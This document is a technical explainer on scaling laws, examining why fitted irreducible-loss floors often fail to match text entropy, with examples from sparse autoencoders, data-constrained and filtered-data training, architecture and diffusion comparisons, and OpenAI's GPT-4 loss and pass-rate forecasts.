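The Direct Approach works only if the fitted floor equals the entropy of the text. But a regression can return a positive floor even when there is no entropy to estimate. OpenAI researchers found this in 2024 with sparse autoencoders, which are trained to reproduce their input. When language models are trained on a small amount of text, their loss also levels off well above the entropy, at a value that depends on the training method.

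### A floor for a copying task

A language model represents each token internally as a long list of numbers, called activations. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders to compress and reconstruct the activations of GPT-2 small, GPT-4 and some smaller relatives of GPT-4. A sparse autoencoder is a network with many internal units, called latents, that uses only a few for each input. The ones in this study kept the k most active latents and set the rest to zero. Researchers use sparse autoencoders hoping that each latent will correspond to a recognisable concept. The largest in the study had 16 million latents.

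The loss was the squared error of the reconstruction, divided by the error from always guessing the average activation. Nothing about this task is unpredictable, because the autoencoder receives the same numbers it has to output. A large enough autoencoder could copy them perfectly even with k = 1, by having a latent for every possible input. Gao and colleagues therefore expected no irreducible loss, but their fits were substantially better with a constant than without one. For GPT-4 the constant was

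exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k),

which is about 0.20 for 32 active latents and 0.18 for 128.

They do not fully understand why. They hypothesize that activations are a mixture of components, some with more structure than others, and that the error on the less structured ones falls more slowly as the autoencoder grows. To test this, they trained autoencoders on the extreme case of pure noise, using lists of 768 random numbers, about as long as the activations of GPT-2 small. The error fell with an exponent of 0.04, compared with about 0.26 for the real activations. At these rates, halving the error takes 14 times as many latents for the activations and 34 million times as many for the noise.

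A component that shrinks this slowly is easy to mistake for a constant. Suppose the total error is x^−0.26 + 0.2x^−0.04, where x is the number of latents relative to the smallest autoencoder. The last column comes from a power law plus a constant that passes through the first three totals:

| x | Structured part | Noise part | Total | Fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.200 | 1.200 | 1.200 |
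| 10 | 0.550 | 0.182 | 0.732 | 0.732 |
| 100 | 0.302 | 0.166 | 0.468 | 0.468 |
| 1,000 | 0.166 | 0.152 | 0.318 | 0.320 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.015 | 0.105 | 0.120 | 0.148 |

The fitted curve has a floor of 0.129 and predicts the fourth total to within 1%, but the true total has no floor and is below 0.129 by the last row.

The noise experiment makes this explanation plausible, but it does not show that GPT-4's activations contain anything like noise. Similarly, if models learn some patterns in text extremely slowly, the fitted E will include the loss from those patterns.

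### 200 million tokens and unlimited compute

Spending on pretraining compute grows about fourfold a year, while web text grows by about 3%. In *Pre-training under Infinite Compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) asked how best to train a model when only text is scarce. They trained every model on the same 200 million tokens of web text and measured its loss on the same held-out text.

The standard approach is to train on the text several times and make the model larger. Both lowered the loss at first and then raised it, because the models overfitted, learning details of the training text that do not carry over to new text. The lowest loss was 3.75 nats per token.

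The usual remedy for overfitting is regularisation. One form of it, weight decay, shrinks all the parameters slightly at every training step. Developers normally set it to 0.1, but the best value for the largest models in this study was 3.2, about 30 times higher. Once the team had tuned weight decay, learning rate and the number of passes for each model size, larger models were always better. Their losses followed

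L = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02,

where N is in billions of parameters. The fit used four models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, and it later predicted the losses of models with 1.5 and 3.2 billion to within 0.01 nats.

The team also tried ensembles, which average the predictions of several models trained separately, from different random starting points and with the data in a different order. Ensembles of 300-million-parameter models approached a lower loss than a single model of unlimited size. The best results came from making each member overfit slightly, perhaps because the members then learn different things from the text.

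| Training recipe | Lowest loss (nats per token) | How the team obtained it |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.75 | Measured |
| Regularised, unlimited model size | 3.43 | Extrapolated |
| Ensemble of 300-million-parameter models, unlimited number | 3.34 | Extrapolated |
| Same ensemble, with settings tuned for it | 3.27 | Extrapolated |
| Ensemble with unlimited number and size of models | 3.17 | Extrapolated |

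An ensemble of eight models had a measured loss of 3.32 on the same held-out text as the regularised models, so the entropy of the text can be no higher than 3.32. The regularised models' asymptote of 3.43 therefore overestimates the entropy by at least 0.11 nats. Removing this excess loss takes a better recipe, such as ensembling, because it would remain even with unlimited model size.

Kim and colleagues trained a single 300-million-parameter model on a mixture of the original text and text generated by the ensemble's members. It reached a loss of 3.36, below the limit for regularised models of any size, so the ensemble's lower loss is not only due to its having more parameters.

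The 3.17 is an estimate of the entropy plus any extra loss that remains because 200 million tokens are not enough to learn the true probabilities with this recipe, so it need not equal the entropy either. It is also less certain than 3.43, because it comes from fitting a curve to the asymptotes of other curves. Refitting the regularised curve with different random seeds moved its asymptote by at most 0.02, but the team did not run this check on the combined recipe and advises treating all the asymptotes as rough estimates.

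The team estimated that the standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much text, or about a billion tokens, to reach a loss of 3.17. An actual ensemble of five 1.4-billion-parameter models, with no extrapolation to unlimited size, matched the standard recipe trained on 3.75 times as much data.

The team then repeated the experiments with up to 1.6 billion tokens and extrapolated each recipe to unlimited data. The floors were all between 1.89 and 1.96, with exponents of 0.23 to 0.24. If every recipe would learn the true probabilities given unlimited data and compute, they should all have the same floor, the entropy. The recipes could still differ in how much data they need. With a floor of 1.9, the reducible loss at 200 million tokens is 1.85 for the standard recipe and 1.27 for the combined one. At these exponents, the standard recipe needs about five times as much data to match the combined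 one, and the multiple would be the same at any scale.

The agreement between the floors is encouraging, but each curve has three constants fitted to only four points. Even the best recipe's loss at 1.6 billion tokens is about 0.8 nats above its supposed floor.

### What a repeated token is worth

The Chinchilla formula assumes that a model sees each token once. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* extends it to repeated data, using experiments with more than 400 models and up to 1,500 passes over the same text. The idea is that each pass teaches the model a little less than the one before. If the text has U tokens and every repeat is worth a fraction 1 − δ of the previous pass, the total is worth

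U + (1 − δ)U + (1 − δ)²U + …

new tokens. However long this continues, the repeats add up to no more than U(1 − δ)/δ. Writing R* for (1 − δ)/δ and R for the number of repeats after the first pass, the paper approximates the sum by

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*)).

D′, the effective amount of data, replaces D in the Chinchilla formula. The fit gave an R* of about 15.4, so each pass is worth about 6% less than the one before. The next table applies this to 100 billion tokens of text, using the paper's constants for C4, the web-page dataset used to train its models.

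| Passes | Tokens processed | Effective tokens | Data penalty (nats) | Penalty if all tokens were new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 billion | 100 billion | 0.196 | 0.196 |
| 4 | 400 billion | 373 billion | 0.124 | 0.120 |
| 16 | 1.6 trillion | 1.06 trillion | 0.085 | 0.074 |
| 40 | 4 trillion | 1.52 trillion | 0.075 | 0.053 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 1.64 trillion | 0.073 | 0 |

Training on the same text four times lowers the loss almost as much as training once on four times as much text. In one experiment, a model with 8.7 billion parameters made four passes over 44 billion tokens and ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than that of a model trained once on 178 billion. After about 16 passes, further repetition lowers the loss very little.

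The formula also discounts parameters beyond the number that suits the amount of text. With 100 billion tokens, unlimited passes and unlimited parameters, the lowest loss it allows is

1.87 + 0.103 + 0.073 = 2.05 nats,

where 0.103 is the remaining penalty for model size. Anyone who fitted a curve to models trained on this text alone would therefore find a floor of about 2.05, even though E in the formula is 1.87.

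The discount formula is flawed because the loss it predicts can never rise. The paper left most of the overfitted runs out of its fit, and the formula badly underestimated the loss of models trained for 44 passes. The paper suggested that suitable regularisation could prevent the rise, and the results with higher weight decay support this. Those results also imply that R* is not a fixed property of text, since a better training recipe gets more out of the same tokens.

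Later scaling laws include overfitting explicitly. In *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026), repeated tokens count as fully as new ones in the data term, but each extra pass adds a larger penalty than the last, and the penalty is worse for models that are large relative to their data. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (2026) also uses a law with an overfitting penalty. Bryant (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, proposes

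L = E + (L₀ − E) × h/(1 + h), with h = a/N^α + b/T^β + cN^γ/D^δ.

T is the number of examples processed, D is the number of different examples, and L₀ is the loss of a model that has learned nothing. The last term in h represents overfitting, so it grows with model size and shrinks with more data. The loss approaches E only as h approaches zero, which cannot happen with D fixed because enlarging the model reduces the first term in h but increases the last. The formula therefore separates the floor for a limited dataset from E.

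### Cleaner text changes every constant

Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*, studied the effect of changing the text itself. They made 23 datasets from a large collection of web pages. Fourteen were filtered versions of the collection, and the other nine came from experiments in which a language model rewrote pages as clear articles, questions and answers, or textbook chapters. They trained over 2,000 models with 100 million to 8 billion parameters and fitted the Chinchilla formula separately for each dataset.

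Earlier work had often treated better text as equivalent to more text, which would change only the data term. In this study, all five constants changed, including both exponents. Here are the exponents and floors after successive filters:

| Training text | Exponent for model size | Exponent for data | Fitted floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting collection | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.35 |
| Offensive pages removed | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
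| Garbled text and code also removed | 0.39 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| Exact duplicates also removed | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.05 |

The changes vary in direction, and a higher exponent usually came with a larger coefficient, which partly cancels its benefit. As a result, the curves for different datasets cross. The dataset with the lowest loss for small models may not be the best for large ones, so choosing a filter from a small experiment can give the wrong answer. Extrapolated to the compute used for Meta's Llama 3.1, the best number of tokens per parameter differs between datasets by a factor of up to 182. That is at least ten thousand times the compute of the filtering experiments, so the figure may be far off.

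The floors are harder to believe than the exponents. A floor of 0.05 would mean that web text is almost perfectly predictable, and removing duplicates cannot make new pages that easy to predict. The rewriting experiments gave floors of 1.41 to 1.53, including 1.42 for web text that was not rewritten. Those experiments used up to 200 billion tokens, while the filtering experiments stopped at 40 billion, so the difference in floors may be due more to the length of the runs than to the text.

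Ardalani and colleagues fitted the formula to 299 combinations of training set and test text. The floor was below 0.1 in 59% of the fits. The share was 82% among fits with fewer than 30 runs, but only 26% among those with more than 45. When the training and test text came from the same source, the floor fell to zero unless the fit included models of at least 2 billion parameters and runs of at least 5 billion tokens. A near-zero floor is therefore usually a sign that the runs were too few or too small.

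The researchers then changed the regression to pull E towards a rough estimate based on word frequencies, which cut the share of near-zero floors to 3.3%. The exponents still differed between datasets, which is good evidence that the text causes these differences. The new floors are less informative because they partly reflect the estimate, which includes a factor of 0.05 that the researchers chose to bring it into the range of real losses.

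### Floors on different test texts

A model that has learned its training text perfectly still gives the wrong probabilities for a different kind of text. Its loss on the test text can then fall no lower than about

entropy of the test text + KL divergence from the test text to the training text.

With enough data, a model trained on the coin that lands heads nine times in ten approaches a loss of 0.325 nats on that coin. Its average loss on a fair coin is then 1.20 nats, of which 0.51 is KL divergence. A model trained on the fair coin approaches 0.69 nats on that coin. Comparing 0.325 with 0.69 makes the first model look better, although each has learned its own coin perfectly.

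Filtering can mislead in the same way. If a developer removes telephone numbers from both the training and the test text, the floor falls because telephone numbers are hard to predict, even if the model gets no better at predicting the remaining text. A fair comparison uses the same test text for both models, which is why Ardalani and colleagues tested all their models on a common set of texts. For its experiments that mixed computer code into the training text, *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* compared models on 19 language tasks instead of by loss.

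Fitted floors are still unreliable when every training set is evaluated on the same test text. Floors were near zero in 92% to 100% of the fits for specialised test texts such as code and academic papers, but in at most 23% of the fits for general texts such as books and web pages. The ranking of training sets by floor also changed with the test text. The average rank correlation between test texts was 0.34 for the filtered datasets and 0.54 for the rewritten ones, where 1 would mean the same ranking every time.

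The Chinchilla refit gives a floor of 1.82, which is close to the 1.89 to 1.96 from the unlimited-compute experiments. But these floors are for different texts, so their closeness is not evidence that language has an entropy of about 1.9 nats per token.

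## Changing the architecture or the training objective

Entropy is a property of the text, so two architectures that get the same tokens and context have the same lowest possible loss. The coefficients and exponents in their scaling laws can still differ, because one architecture may learn the same patterns with less compute. Researchers have to estimate the lowest possible loss, and using a separate estimate for each architecture can reverse the result of a comparison between them.

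### When two architectures share a floor

The fitted floors of two architectures should agree only if both could eventually learn everything. *Coupled Scaling* (Wang, 2026) shows this with a toy model in which the target is a sum of independent components and each architecture can represent only some of them. With unlimited resources, the loss falls to the total squared size of the components that the architecture cannot represent. Two architectures that can represent the same components have the same floor, even if they learn them in a different order and at different speeds.

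In text, a shorter context has the same effect, so a network that sees only ten tokens has a higher floor than one that sees a thousand. If both networks see the same context, giving them different floors needs some other justification.

### Models with and without a visual encoder

Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) compared two designs for models that read both text and images in *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* The usual design passes each image through a visual encoder, a separate network already trained to represent images. The other feeds patches of raw pixels into the language model, which has to learn to represent images from scratch. The researchers trained both designs on the same data at six compute budgets from 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP and measured the loss on text that accompanies images.

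They fitted L = E + K/C^γ, where C is compute, with the same E of 0.403 for both designs. The exponent γ was 0.378 without the encoder and 0.300 with it. At the largest budget, the design without an encoder still needed about 1.6 times as much compute to reach the same loss, but the fitted curves cross at about 6 × 10^21 FLOP. On text without images, where the encoder is not used, the exponents were almost identical (0.097 and 0.098).

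The prediction that the curves will cross depends on the shared floor. The table below illustrates this with made-up losses. It has two curves for each design, one with the shared floor of 0.40 and one with a separate floor (0.35 with the encoder and 0.43 without).

| Relative compute | With encoder, shared floor | With encoder, own floor | No encoder, shared floor | No encoder, own floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
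| 1 | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| 3.2 | 0.612 | 0.615 | 0.659 | 0.656 |
| 10 | 0.550 | 0.550 | 0.568 | 0.568 |
| 40 | 0.499 | 0.493 | 0.499 | 0.506 |
| 1,000 | 0.438 | 0.416 | 0.429 | 0.449 |

If the experiments cover only the first three rows, the two versions of each curve differ by at most about 0.003, which is as large as the typical error in one of Chen and colleagues' fits. The design without an encoder catches up at 40 times the smallest budget and then stays ahead if the floor is shared, but never catches up if the floors are separate. A regression free to fit two floors could give either result, depending on small errors in a few losses.

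This is why Chen and colleagues imposed a common floor, which they call a structural assumption that their runs could not establish. They repeated the fit with shared floors from 5% to 145% of the original value, and the design without an encoder had the higher exponent in every fit. The crossover was more sensitive to the floor, moving between 4.8 × 10^21 and 9.0 × 10^21 FLOP when the floor changed by 10% in either direction.

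The sweep moved both floors together, so it tests the value of the shared floor but not whether the designs share one. If the raw-pixel design cannot learn something that the encoder provides, its true floor is higher and the crossover may never happen. The exponent gap also depends on what counts as compute. The figures above leave out the encoder's operations. Including them narrows the gap from 0.078 to 0.016, but also makes the design without an encoder look better at any given loss.

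### From LSTMs to transformers

Before transformers, many language models were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks). An LSTM reads one token at a time and has to squeeze everything it remembers into a memory of fixed size, while a transformer can look back at every token in its context window. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small versions of both on C4, with at most 29 million parameters. They subtracted a floor of 1.9 nats from every loss and fitted the rest:

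- transformer: reducible loss = 86.2/C^0.093
- LSTM: reducible loss = 39.7/C^0.067

The exponents differ, so the transformer's efficiency advantage over the LSTM depends on scale. The next table shows how much compute a transformer needs to match an LSTM, calculated from these constants.

| LSTM compute (FLOP) | Loss (nats) | Transformer compute for the same loss (FLOP) | Transformer's advantage |
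|---|---|---|---|
| 10^16 | 5.26 | 1.4 × 10^15 | 7 times |
| 10^18 | 4.37 | 3.9 × 10^16 | 26 times |
| 10^20 | 3.71 | 1.1 × 10^18 | 94 times |
| 10^22 | 3.23 | 3.0 × 10^19 | 340 times |

The last two rows are well beyond the range of the experiments and depend on the small difference between the exponents. When Gundlach and colleagues changed that difference by 25% in either direction, while keeping the loss at 10^16 FLOP at its measured value, their estimate of total algorithmic progress by 2023 ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. Changing the assumed floor affected the estimate much less.

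Their evidence that the two architectures share a floor is weak. Fits to each family returned values close to 1.9, but they had restricted the search to values from 1.3 to 2.2, and the fitted curves suggest that even their best models were about 2 nats above the floor. The floors might also differ because the LSTM may never have learned to use distant text. Each of its training updates used stretches of only 32 tokens, while the transformer had 128 tokens of context.

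Most later changes to the transformer made little difference to the exponent. A version with older components had an exponent of 0.089, compared with 0.093 for the modern one, and most of the improvements that Gundlach and colleagues tested individually were worth less than a factor of two each. The other change whose value grew with scale was the switch from Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 advice on model size to the Chinchilla advice. Gundlach and colleagues calculated that this switch, which involves no new architecture, was worth a factor of 3.7 at 2023 compute levels.

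*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that algorithms had become about 20,000 times more efficient in nine years, and credited the transformer with a factor of about 7, or a fifth of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Gundlach and colleagues could account for a 3,360-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, and attributed 88% of it, also on a logarithmic scale, to the transformer and the Chinchilla advice. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* suggests that people may have mistaken the growing benefit of one old idea for a steady supply of new ones. Measured against an LSTM, the efficiency of the largest models appears to grow by about 63% a year as budgets rise, even if nobody invents anything.

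### How a small test can pick the wrong design

A design with a higher exponent can still start out behind if it has a larger coefficient. The fitted curves for LSTMs and transformers cross at around 10^13 FLOP. Below that, the LSTM should have the lower loss, so someone choosing between them at 10^12 FLOP would have rejected the transformer. The exact crossing point means little, though, because the fits begin at 10^16 FLOP and the curves are extrapolated far below that. The visual encoder is a more practical case, since a comparison at 10^21 FLOP favours keeping it but the extrapolation to 10^22 favours removing it.

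Gundlach and colleagues point out that researchers may have discarded useful ideas for this reason. One remedy is to train each design at several scales and compare how fast the losses fall. This takes more compute than a single test, and it works only if the comparison uses the same floor for both designs or there is good evidence that their floors differ.

### Predicting one loss from another

A better architecture could simply reach a given loss with less compute, or it could learn something different from the same text. Loss-to-loss laws help to tell these apart by removing compute from the comparison. Suppose a model's losses on two texts, x and y, both follow scaling laws:

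L_x = E_x + a/C^γ and L_y = E_y + b/C^δ.

Solving the first equation for C and substituting it into the second gives

L_y = E_y + K(L_x − E_x)^κ, with κ = δ/γ.

Each training setup therefore traces a curve, and more compute moves a model along it towards lower loss. A change that only makes training more efficient does the same, but one that affects what the model learns can put it on a different curve.

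Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, compared more than 6,000 checkpoints, saved at different points in training. Their models included Llama, a transformer, and Mamba, which like an LSTM carries a fixed-size summary of the text so far. Switching between the two architectures hardly moved the curves. Model size, context length and the optimiser settings they tried made almost no difference, and the tokeniser made only a small one. Changing the training text moved the curves substantially. Here are the results for models with about 420 million parameters after about 8 billion tokens:

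| Training text | Model | Loss on FineWeb-Edu | Loss on the Pile | Average loss on test answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu (educational web pages) | Mamba | 2.90 | 4.02 | 3.88 |
| | Llama | 2.90 | 3.89 | 4.04 |
| The Pile (mixed sources) | Mamba | 3.32 | 2.75 | 4.70 |
| | Llama | 3.32 | 2.75 | 4.68 |
| C4 (general web pages) | Mamba | 3.31 | 4.13 | 4.75 |
| | Llama | 3.29 | 4.05 | 4.78 |

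The models trained on the Pile and on C4 have nearly the same loss on FineWeb-Edu, but their losses on the Pile differ by more than a nat. A model's training text predicts its loss here much better than whether it is a transformer.

This is compatible with the large advantage of transformers over LSTMs, because two architectures can lie on the same curve and still need very different amounts of compute to reach a given point. It doesn't establish that Llama and Mamba have the same floor. The floors in Mayilvahanan and colleagues' formula depend on the training text as well as the test text, and the researchers had to estimate them from models whose losses were still well above the floors.

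### How much progress came from data

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to measure how much data and model design had each contributed to pretraining progress. They took a published model recipe and a public text dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained models on combinations of the two with up to 10^19 FLOP. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, and the datasets from OpenWebText, with about 9 billion tokens, to the much larger and more carefully filtered UltraFineWeb.

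They could not score these models fairly by loss, since any test text would favour the models trained on similar text. The Pile column above shows how large that advantage can be. Instead, they used ten relatively easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions. At 10^19 FLOP, better data reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and better model recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The two effects were mostly independent, so their sum explained 88% of the variation in scores.

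GPT-2 was already a transformer, so the factor of 3.7 leaves out the switch from LSTMs and need not conflict with the view that most algorithmic progress came from the transformer. Gundlach and colleagues trained everything on the same text, so they could not measure gains from data. With the transformer as the starting point, both studies find fairly modest gains from model design at small scale.

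The result may not hold for larger models. Patel and Han suggest that small models benefit more from careful filtering because they have less capacity to spare, and that a large model may do better with more text of lower average quality than with many passes over a small, clean collection. They also argue that much work on model design was meant to make very large training runs possible, which their experiment could not measure.

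### Text diffusion and other objectives

Changing what a model has to predict makes losses even harder to compare. Reinforcement learning does not directly produce a loss on text. Text diffusion models do, but the loss usually reported for them is not the same quantity as a next-token loss.

In masked diffusion, training hides a random share of the tokens in a text, and the network predicts them from the visible tokens on both sides. To generate text, the network starts with every token hidden and gradually fills them in, often several at a time, which can be faster than generating them one by one.

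A model that predicts tokens in random order has, in principle, the same floor as one that predicts the next token. The probability of a text can be calculated by predicting its tokens in any order, and a perfect predictor gets the same answer each time, but an imperfect model gets different answers. Suppose a model gives a two-token text a probability of 0.20 when it predicts the left token first and 0.05 when it predicts the right token first. If it picks the order at random, the text has a probability of 0.125, and the exact loss is ln(1/0.125) = 2.08 nats. A long text has too many orders to add up, so researchers average the loss over random orders instead, which here gives (1.61 + 3.00)/2 = 2.30 nats. This average is an upper bound on the exact loss.

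A scaling law fitted to a bound on the loss describes both the exact loss and the gap between that loss and the bound. If the gap shrinks as models grow, this changes the fitted exponent, and any part of the gap that remains at every scale is included in the fitted floor.

Wang, He and colleagues (2026) measured how scoring affects the compute gap in *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models*. An earlier study had found that masked diffusion needs about 16 times as much compute as next-token training. Using the bound at 10^20 FLOP, they got 17.8 times. They then scored the same trained models exactly, for a generator that always fills in the token it is most confident about, and the figure fell to 12.8. On their fitted curves, the change in scoring lowered the diffusion loss only from 2.83 to 2.78 nats, compared with 2.38 for next-token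 models.

The exact score applies to a particular way of generating text, while the bound applies to a generator that picks its order at random. The score can therefore be higher than the bound, and in a few runs it was, slightly. Different designs narrowed the gap further. When the model generated text in blocks from left to right, with diffusion only within each block and separate networks for reading and writing, it needed 7.8 times the compute of next-token training for blocks of 32 tokens and 3.0 times for blocks of four. This may be partly because smaller blocks make the task more like next-token prediction, which is equivalent to using blocks of one token.

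Even with exact scores, the constants are hard to compare. Wang and colleagues used power laws without a floor for their main results, then refitted the losses with various floors shared by all the designs:

| Assumed floor (nats) | Typical error of the fit (nats) | Exponent, next-token | Exponent, diffusion in blocks of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0059 | 0.062 | 0.063 |
| 1.2 | 0.0037 | 0.115 | 0.108 |
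| 1.5 | 0.0031 | 0.147 | 0.131 |
| 1.8 | 0.0039 | 0.203 | 0.167 |

Floors from 1.2 to 1.8 fit almost equally well, although the next-token exponent nearly doubles over that range. The choice of floor also affects which objective improves faster. With no floor, diffusion improves very slightly faster and would eventually catch up, but with any of the other floors in the table, next-token training improves faster and its advantage grows. Runs with three times the largest fitted budget provide evidence for a positive floor. Their losses were about 1.1% higher than predicted by the power laws without a floor, and a floor of 1.5 reduced the errors to less than 0.01 nats. According to Wang and colleagues, however, an earlier study by von Rütte and colleagues fitted a floor of about zero for diffusion models. As with the near-zero floors for filtered web text, the floor probably could not be determined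 from the runs, so comparing this estimate with Chinchilla's 1.69 would be misleading.

Another kind of diffusion, uniform-state diffusion, replaces tokens with random ones instead of hiding them, which leads to a different bound. Sahoo, Lemercier and colleagues therefore argue in *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) that perplexities from different kinds of diffusion are not comparable. They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models of each kind, along with a next-token model. After fine-tuning, the uniform-state model scored highest on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, even though its perplexity was worse than that of the masked and next-token models.

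## The GPT-4 forecast: from loss to performance on tasks

In 2023, OpenAI reported that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with a tiny fraction of the compute. It also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve certain programming problems. But GPT-4 succeeded at another task even though the trend among smaller models suggested it would fail. Loss is an average over every token in a text, while success on a task can depend on a few of them, so an accurate forecast of loss can be a poor predictor of what a model can do. For similar reasons, a positive irreducible loss does not mean that a model has to make mistakes.

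### Forecasting loss and pass rates

OpenAI could not tune a run as large as GPT-4's by trial and error, so it wanted training methods that behaved predictably at every scale. As OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes, the company tested this by fitting a power law plus a constant,

L(C) = aC^b + c,

to the losses of smaller models trained in the same way. C is compute, b is negative and c is the irreducible loss. The smaller models used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI made its prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any results from the run, and the final loss was very close to it. The test text was the company's own computer code, which was not in the training data. GPT-4's loss on it was a little over 1 bit per word.

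The accuracy of the GPT-4 forecast is good evidence that the curve held over a ten-thousandfold increase in compute. It is much weaker evidence about the floor, the irreducible loss c, because curves with different floors can fit the same data almost equally well. For example, the original Chinchilla fit and the refit give similar losses for DeepMind's runs, although their floors are 1.69 and 1.82 nats. OpenAI did not publish the fitted constants or the amount of compute, so outsiders could not work out how far GPT-4's loss was above the floor.

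OpenAI also wanted to forecast something easier to interpret than loss. It chose HumanEval, a set of programming problems in Python. A model attempts each problem many times, and its pass rate is the share of attempts that work. OpenAI fitted

average of −ln(pass rate) = αC^(−k),

where α and k are positive constants. Suppose the average is 3.2 for a small model and 1.6 for one with ten times the compute. The formula then predicts 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2 after three more tenfold increases. Converted back into typical pass rates (geometric means), the five values are 4%, 20%, 45%, 67% and 82%.

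The negative log of the pass rate is itself a kind of loss, in which any working program counts as correct, however the model writes it. OpenAI's formula for it has no constant, so the predicted pass rate approaches 100% as compute grows. Its formula for the loss on code does include a constant, the irreducible term.

OpenAI recorded its predictions before training finished. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how difficult smaller models found them. The published graph covers the third-easiest group, where the prediction was very accurate. The predictions for the other groups were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems.

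The method works only for problems that every model in the fit solves at least once, because it uses the logarithm of the pass rate, which is not finite when the pass rate is zero. It therefore cannot predict when a model will first solve a problem that all the smaller models fail to solve.

### The trend that reversed

GPT-4 unexpectedly did well on a task called Hindsight Neglect, which came from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. The model reads about a bet and has to judge whether taking it was the right decision. For example, someone pays $10 for a 90% chance of winning $100, and loses. The expected gain was $80, so the correct answer is yes.

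The prompt also contains misleading solved examples. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), they include only good bets that won and bad bets that lost. The rule "answer yes if the person won money" fits all of them but gives the wrong answer to the final question.

Among OpenAI's earlier models, larger ones did worse, perhaps because they were better at picking up the misleading pattern. GPT-4 reversed the trend. Extrapolating from the smaller models would have given the wrong forecast, and a smooth loss curve would not have indicated either the decline or the recovery.

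### How an ability can hide in the average

Suppose one token in 1,000 decides whether an answer is right, and a model's probability for that token rises from 0.01 to 0.9. The loss on the token falls from 4.61 to 0.11 nats, but the average over all 1,000 tokens falls by only 0.0045. Another model could get the same reduction by raising its probability for each of the other 999 tokens by less than half a percent, for example from 0.400 to 0.402. The table compares them, starting from an average loss of 2 nats:

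| Model | Probability of the deciding token | Average loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.01 | 2.0000 |
| Learns the deciding token | 0.90 | 1.9955 |
| Improves slightly on everything else | 0.01 | 1.9955 |

A drop of 0.0045 nats would be detectable on a large test set, but the average loss alone would not show which model could answer the question. Further gains in reliability are even harder to detect from the average. Raising the probability of the deciding token from 0.9 to 0.99 makes errors ten times rarer but lowers the average loss by only 0.0001 nats.

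Small differences in loss also add up over long tasks. Interconnects' *How scaling changes model behavior* compares generating text with making computer chips, which can take a thousand steps. If each step succeeds 99.9% of the time, the whole process succeeds 36.8% of the time, compared with about 90% if each step succeeds 99.99% of the time. If these per-step rates were a model's probabilities for the correct tokens, the difference in average loss would be only 0.0009 nats.

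The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the model cannot repair them. But a model could make no errors on nine tasks in ten and get 1% of the steps wrong on the tenth. It would still get 99.9% of all steps right, but it would complete about 90% of the tasks rather than 37%. So even the average reliability per step does not determine how often a model completes a task.

In *larger language models may disappoint you* (2021), the blogger nostalgebraist raised the more extreme possibility that most of the human abilities a language model could learn would appear only in "the very last tiny sliver of loss" above the entropy of text, where the differences between models are too small to distinguish from sampling noise. nostalgebraist agreed with enthusiasts for scaling that loss might fall all the way to the entropy, and that a model at that point would have a large share of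 human abilities, but doubted that the abilities would arrive soon enough to matter.

This was a hypothetical, and nostalgebraist no longer endorsed everything in the post by the time it came out. The rare-token example shows that an important ability can account for very little loss, but not that models learn such abilities last. A model with 0.2 nats of reducible loss could learn the deciding token and still have 0.1955 nats left.

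The post also contains a reason to expect earlier progress. Training rewards improvement most where a model is weakest. Raising the probability of a correct token from 0.01 to 0.02 reduces the loss on that token by 0.69 nats, while raising it from 0.90 to 0.91 reduces the loss by 0.01. nostalgebraist concluded that models become passable at everything before they excel at anything, and predicted that larger models would not be "smart" in any way that GPT-3 was not.

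That prediction has failed. Models now complete long, complicated tasks, although the loss of even the best base models is still clearly above the estimated floor. This is partly due to post-training, but post-training worked before pretraining had removed the last of the reducible loss.

### Predicting test scores from loss

Models with the same pretraining loss tend to get similar test scores whatever their size, though some models with equal loss differ in ability. Researchers have therefore tried to predict scores from loss, often with a formula such as

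score = a × e^(cL) + b,

where L is the loss on some chosen text and a, b and c are fitted constants. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, checked how well this kind of curve described 46 tasks from an earlier study. Only 18 of them, or 39%, improved smoothly and predictably. On the rest, scores got worse with scale, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, were very noisy or had no clear trend.

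The experimental setup explains some of these differences. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, scores followed an irregular curve in one study and a clean one in another, and the studies differed in details such as the number of answer options. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one study's scores had no visible trend because its models covered too narrow a range of losses.

The relation between loss and task performance also depends on the text used to measure loss. When loss was measured on text from the C4 dataset, models trained on the RedPajama dataset scored better on CoQA, a set of questions about passages, than models trained on C4 that had the same loss. The models trained on C4 scored better for a given loss when it was measured on computer code.

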